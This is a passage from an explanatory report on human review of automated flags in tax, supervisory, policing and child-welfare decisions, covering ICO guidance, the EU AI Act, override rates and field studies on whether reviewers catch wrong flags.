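The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unselected cases get no review. If Berg's tax agency checked one flag in ten and sent penalty notices for the rest automatically, those notices would be solely automated decisions. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record what the reviewer did.

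In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. Many regulators could describe their own work this way, but the example does not show how closely the manager has to check the data. Older advice is more helpful. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Staff who had to meet volume targets, like those on Robodebt, might well fail this test.

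The ICO treats calculating a tax debt and issuing a penalty as legal effects, and says that freezing someone's bank account can be a significant effect. Its guidance does not mention opening an inspection, so British regulators face the same uncertainty as those in the EU.

A British authority that fails the test can often still use its system, but it must provide the safeguards in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). It must give the person information about the decision, let them respond, arrange for a human to review it if they ask, and allow them to contest it. The authority normally has one month to act on such a request, and can take two more if the case is complex. The ICO calls this later review "human intervention" to distinguish it from human involvement in the original decision.

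An authority with meaningful review owes people none of these four safeguards under the ADM rules. This gives an authority with weak review a reason to present it as meaningful. According to *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, many organisations that claimed human review in recruitment applied it inconsistently or superficially. Applicants did not know that software was making some of the decisions. A taxpayer who is told "an official reviewed your case" also cannot check whether the review was meaningful.

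The ICO consulted on its draft until 29 May 2026. On 13 November, it still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject. In *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the code to carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

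### The AI Act and its gap for supervisors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how developers build a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns how an organisation reached a particular decision. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so having a human on the loop can satisfy it.

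Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will achieve much. The duty falls on developers, but the bias also has causes within the organisation using the system, such as how it organises and motivates its staff. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an official relied too much on a machine requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. Article 14 also covers only awareness of the bias, and an official who knows about it can still give in to it.

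Article 14 has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July and postponed this. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

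Most supervisory AI will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam scoring, public benefits and credit scoring, but it has no entry for choosing which banks to examine or which taxpayers to audit. A supervisor's model for scoring banks is therefore generally not high-risk.

The law-enforcement category could have covered some of these tools, since tax evasion and money laundering can be crimes. Recital 59, part of the Act's preamble, excludes systems meant for use by tax and customs authorities in administrative proceedings. It also excludes systems meant for financial intelligence units, which receive reports of suspicious payments, when they analyse information as an administrative task under EU anti-money-laundering law. A recital guides interpretation and cannot override the articles, but this one is consistent with the list in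 Annex III.

Despite the exclusion, a tax agency's model may enter the law-enforcement category if the agency gives it to investigators who are building criminal cases against individuals. AI that an authority uses to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits is in a high-risk category regardless of recital 59. Some tax agencies also pay out benefits, so they could have one tool that Article 14 covers and another that it does not.

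### What a company can rely on

Article 22 protects only natural persons. Anna Berg can invoke it because she trades under her own name. If she had set up a company to run the same restaurant, the same model could flag the same figures on the company's tax return, but that flag would generally fall outside Article 22 unless the data also counted as information about her.

The company would have to rely on administrative law, which applies whether or not the authority used a machine. Its main protections are the rights to reasons, a hearing and an appeal. The ECB must give reasons for a supervisory decision against a bank and must normally let the bank comment first, although it can act before the hearing in an emergency. The bank can ask an internal board to review the decision and can challenge it before the EU's courts. National authorities have similar duties under their own law and, when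 they apply EU law, under its general principles.

In Britain, the FCA must send a firm a warning notice with reasons before it imposes a fine. The firm can respond, and if the FCA goes ahead, the firm can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. Individuals have these rights too, so Berg could use them alongside Article 22.

These protections apply mainly to the final measure, so they do little for a firm that a model has flagged. A bank gets no hearing on whether the ECB should have picked it for an inspection. A British company cannot appeal the opening of a tax enquiry, although it can ask a tribunal to order the tax agency to close it. If a model flags a bank for unusual loan figures and inspectors then find that documents are missing, the decision will cite the missing documents, and the bank may never learn that a model flagged it. This is reasonable up to a point,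 since the documents are missing whatever prompted the visit. But a firm that a faulty model flags year after year bears the cost of each inspection and may never receive a decision it can appeal.

Reasons and hearings matter more when an authority wants to act on the score itself, for example by refusing a licence. The authority must then explain its decision well enough for the firm to respond and for a court to check it. Saying that the model gave the firm a high score would probably not be enough. An official has to identify which facts about the firm justify the refusal and defend it. In this respect a company can be better placed than a person who relies on Article 22, because it does not have to prove that no human was meaningfully involved.

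## How often do reviewers override automated flags?

Override rates differ widely between systems. In one trial, American judges departed from a risk score's recommendation in about 30% of cases. Staff who check automated hits on airline passengers in the EU reject roughly five in six. The rate depends on what counts as an override, and on the flags as much as on the people checking them, so it does not by itself show whether reviewers are judging independently or rubber-stamping.

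### What a rate can show

Suppose an authority screens 1,000,000 records, of which 1,000 are bad. Its model catches 90% of the bad records and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Because good records far outnumber bad ones, the model raises 9,990 wrong flags and 900 correct ones, so its precision is about 8%.

Perfect reviewers would dismiss every wrong flag and keep every correct one. Their override rate would be about 92%, and they would still never see the 100 bad records that the model missed. If the model's precision were 95%, they would override only 5% of flags. Someone who saw only these two rates might think that one team was independent and the other wasn't paying attention, although both judged every flag correctly.

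A better model would raise precision, but it would have to be far better. To reach 95% precision while still catching 900 bad records, it could wrongly flag only about 47 good records, or one in every 21,000. Screening a group with more wrongdoing is a much easier way to raise precision. If 100,000 of the million records were bad, the original model would raise 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones.

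| Bad records in a million | Good records wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Override rate of perfect reviewers | Bad records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 92% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0047% | 900 | 47 | 95% | 5% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 9% | 10,000 |

A tax agency that screens cash businesses and a police unit that looks for terrorists among air passengers should therefore have very different override rates, even if their models and staff are equally good.

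Real reviewers also make mistakes and, as in the restaurant example, the override rate mixes good dismissals with bad ones. If *p* is the precision, *c* the share of wrong flags that reviewers dismiss, and *m* the share of correct flags that they dismiss by mistake, then:

override rate = (1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *m*

For perfect reviewers, *c* is 1 and *m* is 0, so the rate is 1 − *p*. Very bad reviewers can have the same rate. The reviewers in the first example would match it if they dismissed 92% of flags at random, but only about 74 of the 900 flags they kept would be correct, and they would have dismissed the other 826 bad records that the model had found.

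The override rate is more informative when it differs from 1 − *p*, the share of flags that are wrong. If it is lower, reviewers must have accepted some wrong flags, and if it is higher, they must have dismissed some correct ones. A rate of exactly 1 − *p* doesn't prove either. If the reviewers in the first example overrode only 5% of flags, they would dismiss about 545, and more than 9,400 wrong flags would get through even if all of those 545 were wrong.

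To use this test, an authority needs an estimate of precision that does not come from the reviewers. It could ask a second team to investigate a random sample of flags without telling them what the first team decided. This estimate would also help the authority defend a low override rate in court.

### Alerts: airline passengers in the EU

In the EU's passenger-record system, the subject of *Ligue des droits humains*, staff must confirm or discard every automated match before anyone acts on it. In a review of the system, the European Commission (2020) explained that this check exists so that nobody faces, for example, extra questioning on arrival unless a person has first reviewed the match. All member states had written this duty into national law, and their units enforced it through internal procedures and the design of their computer systems.

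*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, an article by the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that the Court cited Commission figures showing that the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six of the people it flagged. Since staff have to check every match, this implies that reviewers override about 83% of flags and that the flags have a precision of about 17%.

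Human review clearly makes a large difference here. If the units had forwarded every match, police and border guards would have received the names of five people for each one worth their attention. Travellers will usually never learn about matches that officials discard. Many matches may be easy to settle. If a passenger shares a name with a wanted person, an official can often rule the passenger out by comparing dates of birth. It is much harder for a tax official to decide whether a restaurant's odd card receipts have an innocent explanation.

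But the figure can't show how accurate the reviewers are. A match counts as false because a reviewer rejected it, so the precision and the override rate come from the same decisions. If officials mistakenly cleared a dangerous passenger, the statistics would record one more false positive. Finding such cases would require an independent check of a sample of rejected matches.

Reviewers may also discard a match that identifies the right person. Police databases contain people wanted for many kinds of offence, but the passenger-record system is only for terrorism and serious crime. The European Commission describes countries that tell their units not to forward matches for other offences. The software has then correctly found someone in the database, but the reviewer overrides the match because the offence is outside the system's purpose. Some countries search only the relevant parts of the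 databases, so they should have a lower override rate even if their reviewers are just as careful.

EDRi regards the error rate as evidence that the analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime. The Court allowed the system to continue, with manual review as one of the conditions. A post on Verfassungsblog points out that the Court did not say how many false positives would be too many. This leaves open whether a system with almost any error rate could be acceptable as long as people catch the mistakes.

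### Scores that staff can change

Other tools give everyone a score or a category, and staff override the tool by changing the result. Override rates for these tools tend to look low, partly because they include the easy cases. Suppose a tool rates 900 people as low risk and 100 as high risk, and staff change 30 of the high ratings and none of the low ones. The override rate is 3%, even though staff rejected 30% of the ratings that could have harmed someone.

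Three European systems are often cited as cases in which staff very rarely override the software's classification, although they are allowed to. Poland's employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that prisoners will reoffend or become violent. Spanish police use VioGén to help estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner.

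Low override rates like these raise a fair suspicion, particularly where people's circumstances vary as much as they do in a job centre. That suspicion is hard to test with the formula above because precision is difficult to establish. There is no objectively correct profile for an unemployed person. With VioGén, the response to a score can change the outcome. If the police protect a woman whom the software rates as high-risk and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

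### American judges as a contrast

Judges in the United States often receive a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A common tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), combines nine factors to estimate risks such as failing to appear in court or committing another offence. The judge may depart from the recommendation that comes with the score.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on such tools, most of it American, and describe the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the PSA in some cases but not in others. When they saw it, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, an override rate of about 30%. The rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases decided with the PSA and those decided without it.

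The agreement rate of 70% is weak evidence that the score influenced judges. A judge who never saw the score would still have agreed with many of the tool's recommendations, because both consider some of the same facts, such as the charges and the defendant's record. Measuring the score's influence requires knowing how often judges would have agreed without seeing it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial as showing that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

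A regulator can rarely make the same comparison, because its officials usually open a case only after a flag. Without a flag, no official would have opened Anna Berg's file, so there would be no decision to compare. Where officials would review a case anyway, such as a licence application, the regulator could hide the score in a random share of cases and see whether decisions differ.

Judges also had good reasons to disagree with the tools. Studies usually measure such tools by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Tools in that range are useful but leave many errors for a judge to correct. In an analysis by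 Ben-Michael and colleagues, the PSA's recommendations were less accurate than the decisions of judges working alone and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often.

The average rate also doesn't show who benefits when a judge departs from the score. In Virginia, where judges receive risk scores for sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often gave young defendants more lenient sentences than the tool suggested. Being black was associated with departures towards longer sentences. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to replace a recommended default with harsher bond conditions for black defendants than for comparable white defendants, according to research by Albright that Lee and colleagues discuss. An authority that publishes a single override rate could miss a pattern like this. It would need separate rates for different groups, and for overrides that help people and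 those that hurt them.

Override rates can also change over time. The Virginia judges relied on the scores less as the years went by, so a figure from a tool's first few months may soon be out of date.

An experiment at a selective American university tested whether algorithmic scores influenced admissions officers' decisions. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, which estimated the applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. Lee and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different score bands. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. Showing the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed widely.

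The experiment did not measure an override rate, because the scores were not recommendations about whom to admit. They were meant to help staff decide which applications to read early or not overlook. Officers also considered essays, recommendation letters and the university's own priorities. The result may therefore not apply to a tax flag that arrives with a suggested penalty. But a regulator could use the same method to test whether its officials follow a score, without showing any of them a score it knows to be worse, which would be unfair to the people under review.

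### Rankings: Boston's restaurant inspectors

When a system ranks places to inspect, an inspector can override a recommendation just by going somewhere else. The inspector may have rejected the recommendation, run out of time or never looked that far down the list.

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) studies such a system in a large American city. An earlier version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies the city as Boston. The city employed 20 to 30 inspectors, who were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. Their main task was to find the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to public health.

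Between February and March 2016, the city compared three ways of choosing restaurants to inspect. In the first, inspectors ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. In the second, a "data-poor" algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections. In the third, a "data-rich" algorithm used machine learning on past violations and information from the review site Yelp, including ratings, prices and opening hours. The city combined the top restaurants from each method into one shuffled list for each inspector and asked the inspector to work down it.

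Inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. They knew that the city's data team had added restaurants to their own choices, but the city did not tell them that algorithms had picked these restaurants. Dislike of algorithms is therefore unlikely to explain why they did not visit the rest.

The researchers then looked at the 674 restaurants that at least one method had placed in its top 20. More than one method had chosen 176 of them. The rest show how inspectors treated their own ideas and the algorithms' suggestions:

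| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Share passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 42% |
| Data-rich algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 73% |
| Data-poor algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 71% |

Inspectors overrode the algorithms more than 70% of the time, but that figure alone is misleading. They also passed over 42% of the restaurants that they had chosen and the algorithms had not, probably mostly because they ran out of time. The gap of about 30 percentage points between the two rates is better evidence of how much they preferred their own judgement. Nearly every inspector showed this preference, so the gap was not due to a few stubborn individuals.

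Their preference seems to have led inspectors to restaurants with fewer or less serious violations. Inspectors scored each violation at one, two or five points, depending on its severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points when inspected. Those chosen by either algorithm averaged about five points more, roughly one more violation of the most serious kind, such as poor refrigeration. The more sophisticated algorithm did no better than the simple one, although the study was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

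Glaeser and colleagues checked several good reasons an inspector might have had for choosing a different restaurant. Inspectors said that the lists ignored travel distance, but a restaurant picked by an algorithm was often closer than the one they visited next. They did not significantly favour restaurants that were overdue for inspection, had more serious violations or were more popular. They may have trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors expected more problems in older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants, and the restaurants they chose tended to be older than the algorithms' picks.

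Nobody inspected the skipped restaurants as part of the pilot, so the number of violations there is unknown. If inspectors were good at choosing which algorithmic suggestions to ignore, the restaurants they skipped would have had fewer violations than the ones they visited, and the algorithms' advantage would be smaller than it looks. The researchers found no sign that inspectors had picked only the highest-ranked suggestions, but inspectors may still have noticed something the rankings did not reflect. The city also changed how it filled the lists halfway through the pilot, although the results were similar in the weeks before the change.

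A more basic problem with using past violations to judge either side is that some inspectors are stricter than others. A restaurant may have a bad record because a strict inspector visited it, and the algorithm will then flag it for another inspection. In a fair test of a supervisor's model, the people who examine a case should ideally not know why it was chosen.

Boston was probably not unusual in giving inspectors the last word. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 29 inspection departments covering 37 American cities, all of which let inspectors decide what to prioritise. One department with algorithmic recommendations reported that 39% of its 36 inspectors never used them, and only four used them every week. Most override statistics leave out recommendations that nobody opens, although ignoring a recommendation has the same effect as overriding it. The published version, *Decision authority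 and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), extended the interviews to 55 departments and concluded that inspectors overrode recommendations partly to pursue other aims, but without improving the results.

### Rankings: tax audits in Senegal

Tax inspectors in Senegal also resisted an algorithm's choices, but their own choices worked better. The country's tax authority let inspectors choose all the firms they audited until 2018, when it began working with researchers to choose some by computer. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. For full audits, in which a team visits a firm and may request information for months, inspectors chose half the cases and the other half were selected using a risk score. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, inspectors chose 45% of the cases, another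 45% were selected using the risk score, and 10% were random.

The score was a transparent formula that inspectors could understand, not a machine-learning model. One part was based on discrepancies, such as small declared sales when customs records showed large imports. Another was based on how unusual a firm's returns were compared with those of similar businesses. According to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, inspectors received the three main reasons for each full audit that the score had selected. The authority therefore offered the kind of explanation often recommended for opaque models.

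Even so, inspectors were less willing to carry out the algorithm's audits. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues) found that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors. An International Growth Centre (IGC) article gives an earlier figure of 18 points and applies it to full audits. Full audits take far more work than desk audits, so inspectors had more reason to avoid the ones they didn't believe in.

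This gap shows how much more often inspectors left the algorithm's cases undone than their own. As in Boston, it is not an override rate. The gap would be 17 points if inspectors had completed 80% of their own audits and 63% of the algorithm's, but also if they had completed 50% and 33%. The two situations would place very different burdens on firms and on the authority's staff.

Among the audits that went ahead, those selected by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those inspectors had chosen themselves. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, report that the algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. A machine-learning model would have only moderately increased the evasion detected. The researchers see this as consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and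 the limits of the available data.

The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. In 2022, Bachas and colleagues reported that inspectors were only four percentage points less likely to start an audit chosen by the score, counting full and desk audits together, and found no significant difference in the payments inspectors demanded. In a September 2025 abstract, they reported a gap of 89% in detected evasion, but reduced it to 47% in the revised version.

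Part of the difference arises because inspectors chose larger firms. In the early results, the firms they chose had 50–80% more revenue than those selected using the score. Larger firms can owe more even if they hide a smaller share of their income. An authority may therefore prefer the inspectors' list if it wants money quickly, but not if it wants smaller firms to comply.

Inspectors may also have searched less thoroughly in cases they had not chosen. Their superiors pressed them to put equal effort into both kinds of case, but the trial did not change their career incentives, and the law did not allow the authority to change their pay. An inspector who expects to find nothing may stop looking early. The evasion that an audit detects therefore depends on both the flag and the inspector, and the trial cannot fully separate their effects. The Boston study has a similar weakness, though there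 it would make the inspectors' own choices look worse if they searched the algorithms' picks more carefully.

The early results suggested that the score was better than inspectors at finding evasion when there was outside information about a firm, such as customs records or government payments, and that inspectors did better when there was none. Outside information existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. It may therefore make sense for the model to lead where records are plentiful and for officials to lead where they have to rely on local knowledge. Whether an inspector is right to override a flag could also depend on how much outside information there is about the firm.

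Another study from Senegal, however, *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), found that a purely rule-based approach to property tax outperformed both officials' discretion and methods that combined the two. It attributes the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. Audit inspectors may know which firms are hiding income, but the property tax officials apparently knew less than the rules could capture. Together, the two studies suggest that an authority should find out what its staff know before deciding how much freedom to give them.

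Some correct flags do not lead to enforcement. IGC describes research on tax returns from an Indian state, where machine learning could accurately identify ghost firms, which exist only on paper. Inspecting the flagged firms did not necessarily lead to more enforcement, because what the models predicted only roughly matched what the authorities could act on in law. An official who drops such a case may believe the flag but lack the evidence to prove it. If the authority records this simply as an override, it will look like a mistake by the model.

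### What a supervisor would need to count

A financial supervisor that wanted to publish its own override rate would first have to separate the reasons why flags lead to no action. An official may close a flag because the firm has done nothing wrong, the suspected breach is too small to pursue, or there is too little evidence. It is also possible that nobody opened the flag. Only the first case is a false positive, and the last should not count as human review. If the supervisor counted all four as overrides, its staff could appear sceptical of the flags when there were too few staff to review them.

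It would also have to decide what counts as the software's recommendation. This is simple for an alert on a suspicious payment but harder for a search tool like the one the FCA tested with Palantir. Boston's approach would help. A supervisor could ask staff which firms they intend to examine before showing them the model's ranking, then record which firms they visit and what they find. That would show how often the model changed their minds.

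The overridden cases also need some follow-up. A supervisor could send a second official to a small random sample of the firms that the first official cleared or skipped. Most of these visits would probably find nothing, which makes them hard to justify when staff are short. But without them, the supervisor cannot tell whether its reviewers are right to override the flags.

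## Do reviewers catch the flags that are wrong?

Human reviewers catch some wrong flags, but probably fewer than a promise of human review would lead people to expect. In one of the few field studies that could measure this, child-welfare staff rejected 43% of the flags that a model raised only because its data were wrong. Reviewers seem to do best when they can look up the facts behind a flag and have information that the model lacks. They do worse in laboratory experiments, where they usually have neither advantage.

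### Two numbers for a good reviewer

A good reviewer overrides wrong flags and keeps right ones, so judging a reviewer requires measuring both. In the restaurant example, 24 of the 60 flags were wrong, and officials overrode ten of them, or 42%. The other 36 were right, and officials kept 31, or 86%. That left 45 restaurants on the list and raised precision from 60% to 69%.

Either number alone is easy to achieve, as the other reviewers in this table show:

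| Reviewer | Wrong flags overridden | Right flags kept | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in the example | 42% | 86% | 69% |
| Approves every flag | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Dismisses a quarter of flags at random | 25% | 75% | 60% |
| Dismisses every flag | 100% | 0% | No flags left |

Review improves the list only if reviewers are more likely to dismiss a wrong flag than a right one. The officials dismissed 42% of wrong flags and 14% of right ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. The gap was zero for the other three reviewers. To judge whether the review was worth having, the agency also has to decide how many missed under-declarers it will accept to spare innocent owners an audit.

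Reviewers can accept wrong flags because of automation bias, or dismiss correct ones because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a tool, often after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers can measure these errors only if they know which flags were wrong, and in real casework they rarely do.

### A fault at a child-abuse hotline

Staff at the child abuse and neglect hotline run by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a model that gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal courts. If the model predicted a high risk that a child would have to leave home, staff saw a "mandatory" flag, but they could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

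The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look to the model as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the model should have produced. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately showing staff wrong scores for children who might be in danger.

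Staff investigated 66% of the reports that carried a mandatory flag. When the flag was wrong, they investigated 57% and overrode the other 43%. Since 66% is the average for right and wrong flags together, they must have investigated slightly more than 66% of the correctly flagged reports, at least nine percentage points more than for wrong flags. Staff could therefore tell wrong flags from right ones to some extent, but they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged reports.

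"Wrong" here means only that the model would not have raised the flag with correct data. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. Staff may also have had good reasons to decline a correct flag, for example because a colleague had recently investigated the family.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Among the families investigated, more than half of those with understated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff showed a similar ability to spot overstated scores only in the highest band.

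Hotline staff deal with every report, whatever its score, so they can catch cases that the model scores too low. This is the skill they showed most clearly, but it would be of little use to tax officials, who usually see only the cases that the model flags. Regulators promise that reviewers will catch wrong flags, and the evidence that reviewers can do this is weaker.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could look up the original records, which were correct, and that they had done the job before the model existed. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have convinced staff that they didn't need to check the records.

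The fault was also fairly easy to catch. A person who opens a family's file can see that it isn't empty. But if a tax model has learned to flag restaurants for closing in winter, an official who reviews one file at a time may never notice the pattern.

### Team decisions in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a similar score in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, chance determined whether child-protection teams could see a family's score. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people heard the full report read aloud, looked up the score if it was available, and talked until they agreed whether to investigate.

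Children whose scores were available to the teams went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, was lower by a small but statistically significant amount. The teams seem to have become better at choosing which families to investigate among those with similar scores, since they didn't investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores.

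The teams' overrides also appear to have become safer. Without the tool, children who would have received the top score but whom the teams chose not to investigate later suffered far more harm than average. With the tool, children in this group suffered only slightly more harm than average. This difference also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Racial disparities in investigations narrowed with the score. Without it, Black children at below-average risk were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk, but with it the rates were comparable. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

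These results show that the score helped people. Grimon and Mills could not directly test whether people also improved on the score, because the law did not allow a trial in which the score decided alone. They therefore simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, roughly the share that the teams investigated. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without the score. Teams that had the score produced smaller disparities than the rule in every comparison, though some estimates are imprecise. They were also slightly better than the rule at preventing harm, but the difference was not significant.

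Lee and colleagues cite similar evidence from an analysis of Allegheny by Cheng and colleagues. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children, but staff decisions reduced it to 9%.

By design, the Colorado model used family history but not the new allegation, so the teams always knew something important that the score left out. A tax official who sees only the figures the model used has much less to add, unless the official can phone the owner and hear about the bakery that borrowed the card terminal.

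### When reviewers share the model's prejudice

A reviewer may catch wrong flags about some people and miss them about others. This can happen through selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or something the reviewer already believes. An agency's reviewers could therefore have a good overall record of catching wrong flags and still fail to protect a particular group.

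In an online experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct discriminatory advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, and an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives the details.

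The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers trained models to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

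Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which of each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a fair model and some had advice from a generic one. Those with a generic model knew that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and they could see how it graded each characteristic.

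The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory advice than the fair advice. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a bias against women with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians.

Yet the professionals did not follow the models very closely. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals ignored the advice too often to gain its benefits, and its prejudice still affected their choices.

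Participants in the experiment had only a few facts about each applicant and no file to check, so their task was harder than most casework. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer at an agency that rewards extra tax revenue might do the same.

Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and each was told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias in this sense. People may still trust both kinds of advice too much.

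The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from a machine or an expert. But when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They suggest that the then-recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. It isn't clear how long such an effect would last, or whether officials would be as careful with a long queue of real cases.

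### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in human-in-the-loop review.

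The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was more accurate, people made its results worse. One of the studies they discuss shows both patterns with the same AI accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

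Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, and that people who are bad at it don't. If the same is true of inspectors, review should help most in places like Senegal, where tax inspectors chose better cases than the algorithm, and least in places like Boston, where the algorithms' choices appeared better. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so reviewers would probably lower accuracy on more tasks now.

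Besides checking accuracy, a reviewer can listen to the person concerned, apply the law to unusual facts and take responsibility for the outcome. Most of the experiments did not measure these things. An agency that keeps reviewers for these reasons still shouldn't claim that they make its flags more accurate unless it has checked.

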